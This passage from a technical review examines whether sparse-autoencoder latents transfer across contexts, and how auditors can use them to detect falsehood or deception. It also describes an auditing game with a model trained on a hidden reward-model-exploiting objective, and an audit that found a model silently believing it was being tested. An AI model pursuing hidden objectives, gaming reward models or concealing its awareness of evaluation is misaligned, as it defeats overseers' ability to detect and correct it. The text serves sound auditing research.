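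For falsehood, an auditor could start a conversation with one false claim and continue it in three ways: repeating the claim word for word, rephrasing it, or making a different false claim. True claims in the same three patterns would serve as controls. A latent that fires only on the exact repetition responds to the wording. If the novel latents fire on the first falsehood but not on the later ones, the auditor will have to look for falsehood in the dense predictable code as well.

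## Checking whether a latent does the same thing in every context

A latent might fire on false statements in exams, role-plays and long conversations, yet lead the model to correct a falsehood in one context and build on it in another. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that a strong association between a latent and a concept doesn't necessarily mean that editing the latent will have a large effect. To find out what the latent does, an auditor has to edit it in each context and see how the output changes.

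### One direction, two effects

Removing latent $j$ from a reconstruction changes the activation by $-f_j(x)\,d_j$. The direction of this change is the same in every context, but later layers are nonlinear, so its effect can depend on the rest of the activation.

A toy example shows how much this can matter. Let the first coordinate $f$ of an activation be 1 for a false statement and the second coordinate $r$ be 1 in role-play. A later layer has two neurons:

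$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(f - r), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(f + r - 1)$$

The first raises the score of the word "Actually" and the second raises the score of "Indeed". An SAE latent for falsehood adds (1, 0). On a false statement, removing it has these effects:

| Context | Scores with the latent | Scores without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam ($r = 0$) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Role-play ($r = 1$) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

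The model represents falsehood the same way in both contexts but uses it differently. Falsehood adds the same vector and activates the latent equally strongly in each context, but the effects in the two contexts are perpendicular.

Let $v_k$ be the vector that the concept adds in context $k$, and let $g_k$ be the direction in activation space that most increases some output score there. Removing the latent changes that score by roughly $-f_j(x)\, d_j \cdot g_k$. The two-by-two test measures $v_k$, while interventions on a latent measure $g_k$. If $v_k$ rotates between contexts and later layers respond to the new direction, $g_k$ rotates too and a fixed latent loses its effect. A change in the latent's effect across contexts is therefore consistent with a rotation of $v_k$ but doesn't establish one.

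### Removing one latent in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, turn this check into a procedure called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis:

1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the latent is active.
2. In each context, run the rest of the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with every latent in place and once with this latent set to zero.
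3. Subtract the first run's output scores from the second's. The result $\Delta_i$ has one number for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Scale each $\Delta_i$ to length 1 and classify the shape that they form together.

Step 2 uses the reconstruction as the baseline instead of the original activation, because otherwise the SAE's reconstruction error would be mixed in with the latent's effect.

The first question in step 4 is whether the effects all point the same way. With $n$ contexts, the average cosine between them is

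$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A latent counts as having a single direction if $C$ is at least 0.8 and one axis accounts for most of the variation. The latent in the toy example fails this test because its $C$ is 0. When a latent fails, the procedure checks, in order, whether its effects lie on one axis but with both signs, form a few distinct clusters of directions, or fit in a small number of dimensions. Effects spread over many dimensions are labeled "diffuse". If the evidence doesn't support any of these descriptions, the shape is labeled "undefined".

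### Latents for values and latents for operations

Whether a latent should have the same effect in every context depends on its role, which Hoang and colleagues describe with two terms borrowed from programming. A value-like latent stands for fixed information. For example, a latent for Paris is relevant when a prompt asks for the capital of France, discusses European cities or compares tourist destinations, and one might expect it to have similar effects in all three contexts.

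A pointer-like latent helps the model perform an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one sequence-copying prompt, the word "enlarged" follows the random words "attorney impair georgia all berry". When those five words appear again at the end, the model should output "enlarged". The next prompt uses different words, so a latent that helps with copying has to raise the score of a different token in each prompt.

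They studied three SAEs (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka) with about 65,000 latents each, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and used five tasks:

- copying a sequence, as above
- giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words
- applying rules about invented categories
- translating single words, which needs both the prompt's format and the model's own vocabulary
- naming the country that a city is in

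For the first four tasks, they kept latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples and in nearly all the prompt templates. This gave 239 latents, counting each task and SAE separately. For the fifth task, they used latents that a trained mask had selected for changing a city's country without changing its other attributes, such as its language.

The pointer-like latents clearly matter to the model. Removing the nine that they found for the trigger-word task in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But hardly any latents of either kind had one consistent effect:

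| Latents | Number classified | Single direction | One axis or a few clusters | Few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 1.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 66.5% |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |

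The table leaves out 8,750 value-like latents that had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts.

The strict cut-offs make the rarity of single directions less concerning. A latent whose effects have an average pairwise cosine of 0.75 fails the test, but each effect would have a cosine of about 0.87 with their average direction. That might be consistent enough for steering. The large "undefined" share is also hard to interpret, because it includes every case with neither a clear pattern nor a clear lack of one.

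The result for pointer-like latents depends partly on how their effects are measured. A latent that always helps with copying will promote "apple" in one context and "car" in another, so its effects on the vocabulary will look scattered even though its function never changes. An auditor looking for deception faces the same problem, because a latent that makes a model lie might raise the score of "Madrid" in answer to one question and "copper" in answer to another. A better measure is the gap between the scores of the false and true answers, which could be stable even when the scores of individual tokens are not.

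That explanation doesn't work as well for the value-like latents. They concern only countries, and the dictionary adds each one along a fixed direction, but their effects still usually span several dimensions or more. Hoang and colleagues suggest that what replaces the missing information depends on the wording of the prompt. Without a latent for France, for example, the model's output might shift toward another country in one sentence and another language in the next.

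This is good evidence that later layers use the same direction differently in different contexts, at least in the middle of one small model. Hoang and colleagues didn't measure whether the country concept itself has a different vector in each prompt.

### Three reasons for a weak effect

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several possible reasons why steering along a fixed direction fails, including a badly chosen strength, entanglement with other concepts and a geometry that changes with context. Steering may also fail because it pushes the activation off a curved surface. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) split the effect of a small push into three factors to find out which conditions matter.

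They measure a concept by the total probability that the model gives to a list of related tokens. Let $p$ be the model's output probabilities, let $r_c$ be 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others, and let $J_h$ be the matrix that turns a small change in the activation $h$ into changes in the output scores. Pushing the activation by a small vector $v$ changes the concept's probability by approximately

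$$\sigma_p(J_h v)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\cdot\;\text{Corr}_p(r_c,\, J_h v)$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\text{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output scores relative to one another, regardless of which tokens gain. The second, responsiveness, is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability of the concept's listed tokens before the push. It is highest when $q$ is 50% and close to zero when $q$ is near 0% or 100%. The third, alignment, is positive if the push favours the listed tokens and negative if it favours the others.

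Suppose the next word is "green" with probability 20%, "blue" with 50% and "red" with 30%. The responsiveness of "green" is 0.4. If a push raises only the score of "green", by 1 per unit of strength, the capacity is 0.4 and the alignment is 1, so the probability of "green" rises at a rate of 0.16. In another prompt with the same probabilities, the same push might raise only the score of "blue", by the same amount. The capacity is then 0.5 and the alignment is −0.5, so the probability of "green" falls at a rate of 0.1.

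Something similar can happen within one prompt. Shafran and Geva used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed the activation at different tokens along a direction for green. The output was most sensitive at the last token, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The estimated effect on the final answer was 3.2 times larger at "green" than at the last token.

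They then tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 16,000 passages of web text and directions found by subtracting average activations. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Compared with steering when all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

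It is easy to overlook that a model may respond to steering more in some contexts than in others. While the text remained reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the 2.5% most likely. An auditor who steers towards deception in a context where a deceptive answer is very unlikely may therefore see almost no effect, even if the latent has a large effect in other contexts.

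### The best direction in each context

Alignment is the factor most relevant to fixed directions. For each concept, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would promote it most efficiently at each of several positions in eight neutral texts. In early layers, a concept's best directions in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

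Two different directions might still have the same effect, so the best direction from one context was also tested in another. There, it mostly achieved only about 10% to 40% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers.

A single direction can do better than these numbers suggest. If the best directions in any two contexts have a cosine of 0.2, the average of many of them has a cosine of about 0.45 with each one. A direction averaged over many texts should therefore transfer better than one calculated for a single text. Token choice may also explain some of the variation. A concept such as trust has many related words, and the best direction may change simply because a different one is most likely in each sentence.

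Shafran and Geva describe alignment as a match with the "context-specific representation of the concept". But they calculated the best directions from the later layers and the output probabilities in texts where the concept was absent. The experiment therefore shows that the model's response to a direction changes with context, but not how the model would represent the concept if it were present. The finding that probe directions differ by prompt is separate, and neither kind of variation implies the other.

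The experiments didn't use SAE latents either. The formula applies to any direction, including a decoder column, so we expect latents to have the same problem. Hoang and colleagues' results are consistent with that.

### Probes restricted to directions that matter

Within a single context, the output is sensitive to few directions. The median effective number was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the available dimensions. Ordinary linear probes are not restricted to these directions, since a direction may be useful for detecting a concept even if later layers hardly respond to it.

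Shafran and Geva address the problem with causal probes. For each concept and layer, they measure which directions affect the current output and the next seven, averaging over the training examples, and keep up to 128 of the most influential directions. They then train an ordinary linear classifier for the concept, but after every update they project its weights back onto the space that these directions span.

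Causal probes improved steering over ordinary probes by a median of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But they often did no better than subtracting average activations, so most of the gain may come from fixing a weakness of ordinary probes. A causal probe also still has one fixed direction, so although it improves capacity on average, it doesn't adapt to contexts where that direction is poorly aligned.

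In another experiment, Shafran and Geva kept the steering direction fixed but used context to apply it only where the model was likely to respond as intended. At each step, they calculated the product of the three factors at every token so far and steered only at the quarter of tokens where it was highest. This beat steering at randomly chosen tokens in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average.

### Choosing latents by their effect

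AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, had ranked SAE latents below much simpler alternatives. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reply that people had been choosing the wrong latents, because they selected them by the texts that activate them rather than by their effect on the output.

They start by projecting a latent's direction onto the vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens that it appears to promote. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. With $p$ as that token's probability, $r$ as its rank and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

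$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Two latents in Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents scored highly on both measures.

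Selecting by output score improved steering on AxBench, which scores methods from 0 to 2:

| Method, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, in the test by Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
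| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published numbers. Compared with their own results without selection, the gain is smaller, at 86% for layer 20 and 21% for layer 31. This is still useful for a test that needs only one run of the model per latent, though prompting the model worked far better.

Their reply doesn't conflict with the finding that stable effects are rare. The output score uses one prompt, so it can identify latents with a clear effect in that context but can't show that the effect is the same in others. Latents with high output scores also mostly occur in the last third of the model, where less processing remains to change their effects, while Hoang and colleagues studied layer 12 of 26. Shafran and Geva found greater transfer in later layers, which fits this explanation.

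Many late latents mainly promote particular words, so they may show an auditor what the model is about to write but little about why. Steering can also change the output without acting through the concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment that kept a task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. Unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with them. If steering had changed the model's underlying answer, it should have promoted the opposite label after the change. An auditor could run the same check on a falsehood latent by asking the model to answer "A" for true and "B" for false, and then swapping the letters.

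### Latents that take their meaning from the text

The studies above are about how latents are used, but some latents also seem to represent different things in different texts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers both ends of one line.

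In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, some of these pairs track the main ideas of a text. In one article, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite fired on passages about the search for a buyer. In another article, the same two latents separated passages about healthcare from passages about a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents and suggest that the line may act like a register, a storage slot for whatever the text is currently about.

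They tested this by steering. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of text and had it write a continuation. While it wrote, they removed both latents' contributions and added one latent back at twice its earlier strength. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the passages in the original text that had activated the first latent or those that had activated the second. For several pairs of latents, when steering changed this judgment, most of the changes were in the intended direction, including 81.5% of them for one pair in layer 13.

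They then repeated the judgements using passages from other texts that activated the same latents. For the 11 pairs that had responded best to steering, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. A latent with a fixed topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, should have been recognisable from any text that activated it.

The result is suggestive, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might represent something abstract and hard to name. For example, if one latent meant "the main subject" and its opposite meant "background details", both would keep the same meaning but bring up different topics in each text. The experiment also never put the same topic into two texts to see whether it moved from one latent to the other. The result is therefore evidence that a direction can stand for different topics in different contexts, but not that a topic's direction changes.

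Labels for these latents depend heavily on how the auditor samples the examples. A language model gave the casino latent specific labels, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, when the passages came from a single text. It gave vague labels, such as lists of related items, when they came from several texts. A vague label may therefore mean that the auditor should look at the latent one text at a time.

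### Measuring representation and use together

None of these studies measures both a concept's vector and a latent's effect in the same contexts, but the paired statements from the two-by-two test make this possible. For each context, an auditor can calculate the difference vector between false and true statements. On the same statements, they can remove the falsehood latent and measure the change in a fixed behaviour, such as the gap between the scores for "true" and "false" when the model judges the statement. Dividing this change by how strongly the latent fired avoids mistaking weaker firing for a weaker effect.

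| Difference vector | Effect of removing the latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The latent's label and effect both carry over |
| Stable | Changes | Later layers use the concept differently |
| Changes | Changes | The concept's direction has moved, and its use may have changed too |
| Changes | Stable | The latent still affects the answer, but the concept now lies partly along other directions |

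In the third case, the auditor can repeat the removal with the new difference vector in place of the latent. If that restores the original effect, the model probably still uses its representation of falsehood in the same way, and only the direction has changed. Otherwise, how the model uses it has probably changed too.

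## Auditing a model with a dictionary

An auditor might use a dictionary to find concepts that nobody expected, to detect a concept chosen in advance, or to certify that a concept is absent. Splitting, absorption and rotation affect these uses very differently:

| Use | Splitting | Absorption | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unexpected concepts | One piece is enough to start an investigation, though its label may be too narrow | A narrower latent still fires, so there is something to follow up | The auditor needs text from at least one context whose direction has a latent |
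| Detecting a chosen concept | Every piece the auditor leaves out means more missed cases | The main latent misses cases despite a sensible label | A latent found in one context may not work in another |
| Certifying absence | The auditor can't be sure of having found every piece | An inactive general latent is weak evidence | A context that nobody sampled may use a direction that no latent covers |

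Suppose a model represents deception with one latent in exams, another in role-play and a third in long conversations. An auditor who is only exploring could discover the deception through any of the three. An auditor who wants to catch every deceptive reply needs all three, and one who wants to certify that the model never deceives also needs evidence that there isn't a fourth.

### Finding concepts nobody asked about

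The case for dictionaries is strongest in discovery. Peng and colleagues point out that detection and steering require someone to name the concept first, whereas discovery produces the concept as an output. An auditor who can name a concept can usually collect examples and train a classifier on the raw activations, which contain at least as much information as an SAE's reconstruction of them. An auditor who doesn't know which concept to look for can't do this, even if the concept is a familiar one. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a researcher knows what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks on a headline.

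The best-known test of discovery is an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. A reward model scores another model's replies during training. They trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that appeared only in the documents.

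Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a mixture of SAEs, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The team that failed could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

A dictionary helps in this kind of search because it can connect a strange reply to training documents that activate the same latents. But Marks and colleagues also found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data, which needs no dictionary, was a good baseline. The game therefore shows that auditors with a dictionary can find a hidden objective, but not how much the dictionary helped. The objective was also easier to find because it affected replies on many topics. An objective that influenced the model only in role-play would be harder to find, because the relevant latents might never fire on other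 text.

### Comparing a model with a reference panel

A list of active latents doesn't show which of them are unusual for a model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to solve this by comparing a new model with several that researchers have already studied. They train one dictionary, the atlas, on the activations of the whole panel. For a new model they keep the atlas's latents and fit only a new decoder $D$, which predicts the new model's activation $h(x)$ from the panel's latents $z(x)$ on the same text. They then train a second SAE on what the prediction leaves out:

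$$r(x) = h(x) - D\,z(x)$$

Latents of the second SAE represent structure that the panel doesn't account for.

Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and treated Mistral and Qwen in turn as the new one. They planted three objectives in each of these two: promoting a fictional brand of dessert, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The second SAE's top-ranked latent matched the planted objective in all six runs. On Mistral, neither an SAE trained on that model alone nor a crosscoder (a dictionary shared between two models) achieved this. Intervening on the second SAE's directions also stopped the planted behaviour without affecting matched controls.

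The result is promising, but the planted objectives were conspicuous. The second SAE also has a lot of ordinary material to describe, because the atlas left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's unexplained. A fault shared by every model in the panel would also end up in the atlas and look normal.

Rotation could cause false leads here. Suppose the panel has one latent for falsehood in all contexts, but the new model's direction for falsehood rotates in role-play. The new decoder has only one direction for that latent, so it fits an average and leaves the rest in $r(x)$. An ordinary concept would then look like something peculiar to the new model. Wu and Che rightly treat their one unplanted finding, a group of latents in Qwen for emergency powers and law-and-order arguments, only as evidence about Qwen relative to this panel and these prompts.

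### Dictionaries in developers' own audits

Anthropic has used an SAE to assess its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the work, the SAE covered a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and the investigators used gradients to estimate which latents mattered to the output.

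Labels like these are good leads, but they don't show how often the model manipulates someone without activating the latent. The investigators also trained the SAE on one snapshot of the model. If later training rotates some directions, as Sturgeon and colleagues found for truth, the dictionary may fit the final model less well.

Anthropic also uses a method that has no fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions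 did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Since a description can depend on the whole activation, the method may suit concepts whose directions change with context.

An auditor may not need a trained tool such as a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. At spotting harmful text, the neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or similarity, but trained classifiers with labelled examples usually did better still. Neurons are therefore a sensible baseline for any discovery credited to a dictionary.

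Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become less interested in decomposing whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards present-day safety work, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. These changes in priorities don't measure how well SAEs work in audits, although disappointing results in detection were part of the reason for DeepMind's change.

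### SAE latents and linear probes

The obvious alternative to a group of latents is a linear probe trained on labelled activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then tested whether adding this method to five ordinary ones would help someone who picks a method for each task using validation data.

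With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on new examples fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when the data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

The results on unfamiliar data matter most to an auditor. For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues used test data that differed from the training data, for example by using a different language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations usually outperformed the SAE probe on this data.

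One task was to recognise whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. They also checked whether irrelevant latents in the probe caused the drop, but removing them raised the score only slightly.

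This alone doesn't show that the model's direction for living rooms rotates in French. The frozen-probe test used to separate absorption from rotation could help settle whether it does.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a comparison closer to a safety audit. They looked for harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Many requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The training data had four jailbreaks, and the unfamiliar test data had two different ones as well as requests from new sources. Both sets also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question.

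A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents did much worse, even on the training data. A probe on about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the latents to generalize better than the linear probe, because they thought a few interpretable latents would pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe that could use the whole activation.

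Part of the problem was the SAE's training data. When Smith and colleagues continued training the SAE on chat data, they closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. An auditor who cares about role-play might therefore benefit from including it in the training data.

Another part of the problem was reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions and compared them with probes on the raw activations. Using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered until the requests changed, so a test on familiar requests would have missed the problem.

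It is still unclear how much of this is a fault of current SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal dictionary might perform worse than a probe. Smith and colleagues say they are now unsure what an ideal dictionary should achieve. They also mention that Apollo Research, a safety lab, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

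Latents did help in both studies when the data were faulty. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. After seeing this, the researchers cleaned their data, which probably also improved the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that beat ordinary probes on sentences with wrong labels, although both did about equally well on the whole dataset. Labels for deception are probably at least as unreliable as labels for grammar, so this could be an advantage for an auditor.

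A comparison can also overstate the SAE's performance relative to a probe if the probe has less information. Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes each latent's highest value anywhere in a text, and these beat probes on the last token in 19.6% of 60 tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline that could also use every token. An audit should use the same tokens for the probe and the latents.

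### Latents that miss texts like their own examples

Researchers usually label a latent from texts that activate it. These examples can't reveal similar texts that fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure this failure as follows:

1. Collect 15 short excerpts that activate the latent.
2. Ask a language model to write 10 new texts with the same properties, without giving it a label for the latent.
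3. Calculate the share of new texts on which the latent fires. This is its sensitivity.

In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents tested had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 latents whose labels seemed excellent, with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts that should have activated them, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth.

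The quality of the generated texts doesn't seem to explain why some fail to activate a latent. Tian and colleagues showed human judges a mix of these failed texts and genuine examples. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's other examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones.

Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. In a second comparison, it fell with width for all seven types of SAE. One of these was the Matryoshka SAE, so its protection against absorption doesn't fully prevent the decline. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active per token.

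These figures probably overestimate how well latents would do in an audit. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the text was cut to about 20 tokens. In the widest dictionaries, these filters removed 79% of latents, including any that depend on a long conversation. The language model also based its new texts on the latent's own examples, so the texts and the examples probably come from similar contexts. A latent for false exam answers could therefore have perfect sensitivity but never fire on a falsehood in role-play.

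### The same meaning in another script

Serbian offers an unusually clean test of whether labels carry over to a new context, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script and can convert one into the other without losing anything. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. He selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on a sentence in English and on a reworded version in Russian, and whose public labels described content, such as "political leaders". He then measured how often these latents failed to fire on the same sentence in other forms:

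| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the latents missed more than a third of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic, although they had passed a strict test of responding to meaning. Miss rates were higher for forms of text that are probably rarer in the training data.

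The gap between English and Serbian exists partly because Karne chose latents that already fired on the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because he used neither version to choose the latents. In layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones, and this can't be due to a difference in meaning.

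The SAEs had only 10 to 20 active latents per token, which makes gaps in latents more likely. A narrower or more general latent may have fired instead, and Karne didn't check for one. The experiment therefore shows that labels can fail in new contexts, but not why, and it isn't evidence that the concepts' directions rotate. Karne expects that written descriptions from natural language autoencoders could fail the same way. He suggests that labelling systems use examples from several languages and flag latents that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts.

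### Recall and false alarms

If the main latent misses cases in some contexts, the auditor can add latents that cover them. This increases recall, the share of true cases that the group catches, but usually reduces precision, the share of the group's flags that are correct.

In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 false statements. The main latent catches 700 of them, and three context-specific latents catch a further 120, 90 and 50. Each latent also raises 100 false alarms, with no overlap between them:

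| Latents in use | True cases caught | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent | 700 | 70% | 100 | 87.5% |
| Plus the role-play latent | 820 | 82% | 200 | 80% |
| Plus the long-conversation latent | 910 | 91% | 300 | 75% |
| Plus the Serbian latent | 960 | 96% | 400 | 71% |

The last latent adds two false alarms for every true case. That might be worthwhile if a person can review each alarm in a minute, but not if every alarm interrupts a user.

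These percentages depend on the mix of contexts in the test set. Suppose 150 of the false statements occur in role-play, and the main latent catches 15 of them. Its recall is then 10% in role-play and about 81% elsewhere. If half of the false statements in real use came from role-play, its overall recall would be about 45%, even though the latent had not changed. The auditor should therefore report recall separately for each kind of context.

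Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If false statements were ten times rarer in the same amount of text, the full group would catch 96 of 100 but still raise about 400 false alarms, so its precision would be 19%. Low precision is likely to be a problem when detecting deception, which is presumably much rarer in use than in a test set.

### A checklist

An auditor who wants to detect a known concept with a dictionary could work in this order:

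1. Sample the contexts. List the settings in which people will use the model, such as exams, role-play, long conversations and other languages, and collect text from each. Keep some of it aside for the final test.
2. Test transfer. Run the two-by-two test on the raw activations and check whether a frozen probe works across contexts. Let the results guide the choice of SAE.
3. Assemble the group of latents. Search for latents in each context separately, since a search over pooled text will favour the commonest context. Add latents until recall on new examples stops rising, and record the false alarms that each one adds.
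4. Compare the group with a linear probe on the raw activations, using the same examples and the same tokens. Also leave one context out of training at a time and test both methods on it. If the probe catches cases that the latents miss, the information is in the activations but not in the group.
5. Inspect the reconstruction error in each context, as described below.
6. Test the effects. Remove the group's contributions in each context and compare the changes in a fixed behaviour. Repeat this with other latents that fire about as often and as strongly.
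7. Report the contexts covered. For each one, give the recall, the precision and the number of independent samples, and list the contexts that nobody tested.

The fifth step works because a linear probe's score splits exactly into two parts. If $p$ is the probe's direction and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation $x$, then

$$p \cdot x = p \cdot \hat{x} + p \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

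The last term is the part of the score that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Suppose the average gap between false and true statements along $p$ is 2.0 in both exams and role-play, and the reconstructions preserve 1.8 of it in exams but only 0.6 in role-play. The dictionary then loses 10% of the signal in exams and 70% in role-play. Relabelling latents can't fix this, because most of the role-play signal isn't in any of them. The overall reconstruction error might still be the same in both contexts, since falsehood accounts for only a small part of an activation.

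The checklist assumes that the auditor can name the concept. If the auditor is searching for unknown concepts, the first step is still essential, but the auditor should then look for latents that are unusually active in each context, test whether they affect the output, and compare the findings with those from a semantic search or from individual neurons. After finding an interesting concept, the auditor can collect examples of it and go through the rest of the list.

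### What zero misses can support

Suppose the group of latents catches the false statement in every one of $n$ test contexts. This doesn't mean that its miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the contexts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

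If the auditor finds no misses in 300 contexts, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses in 30 contexts, the upper limit is about 10%.

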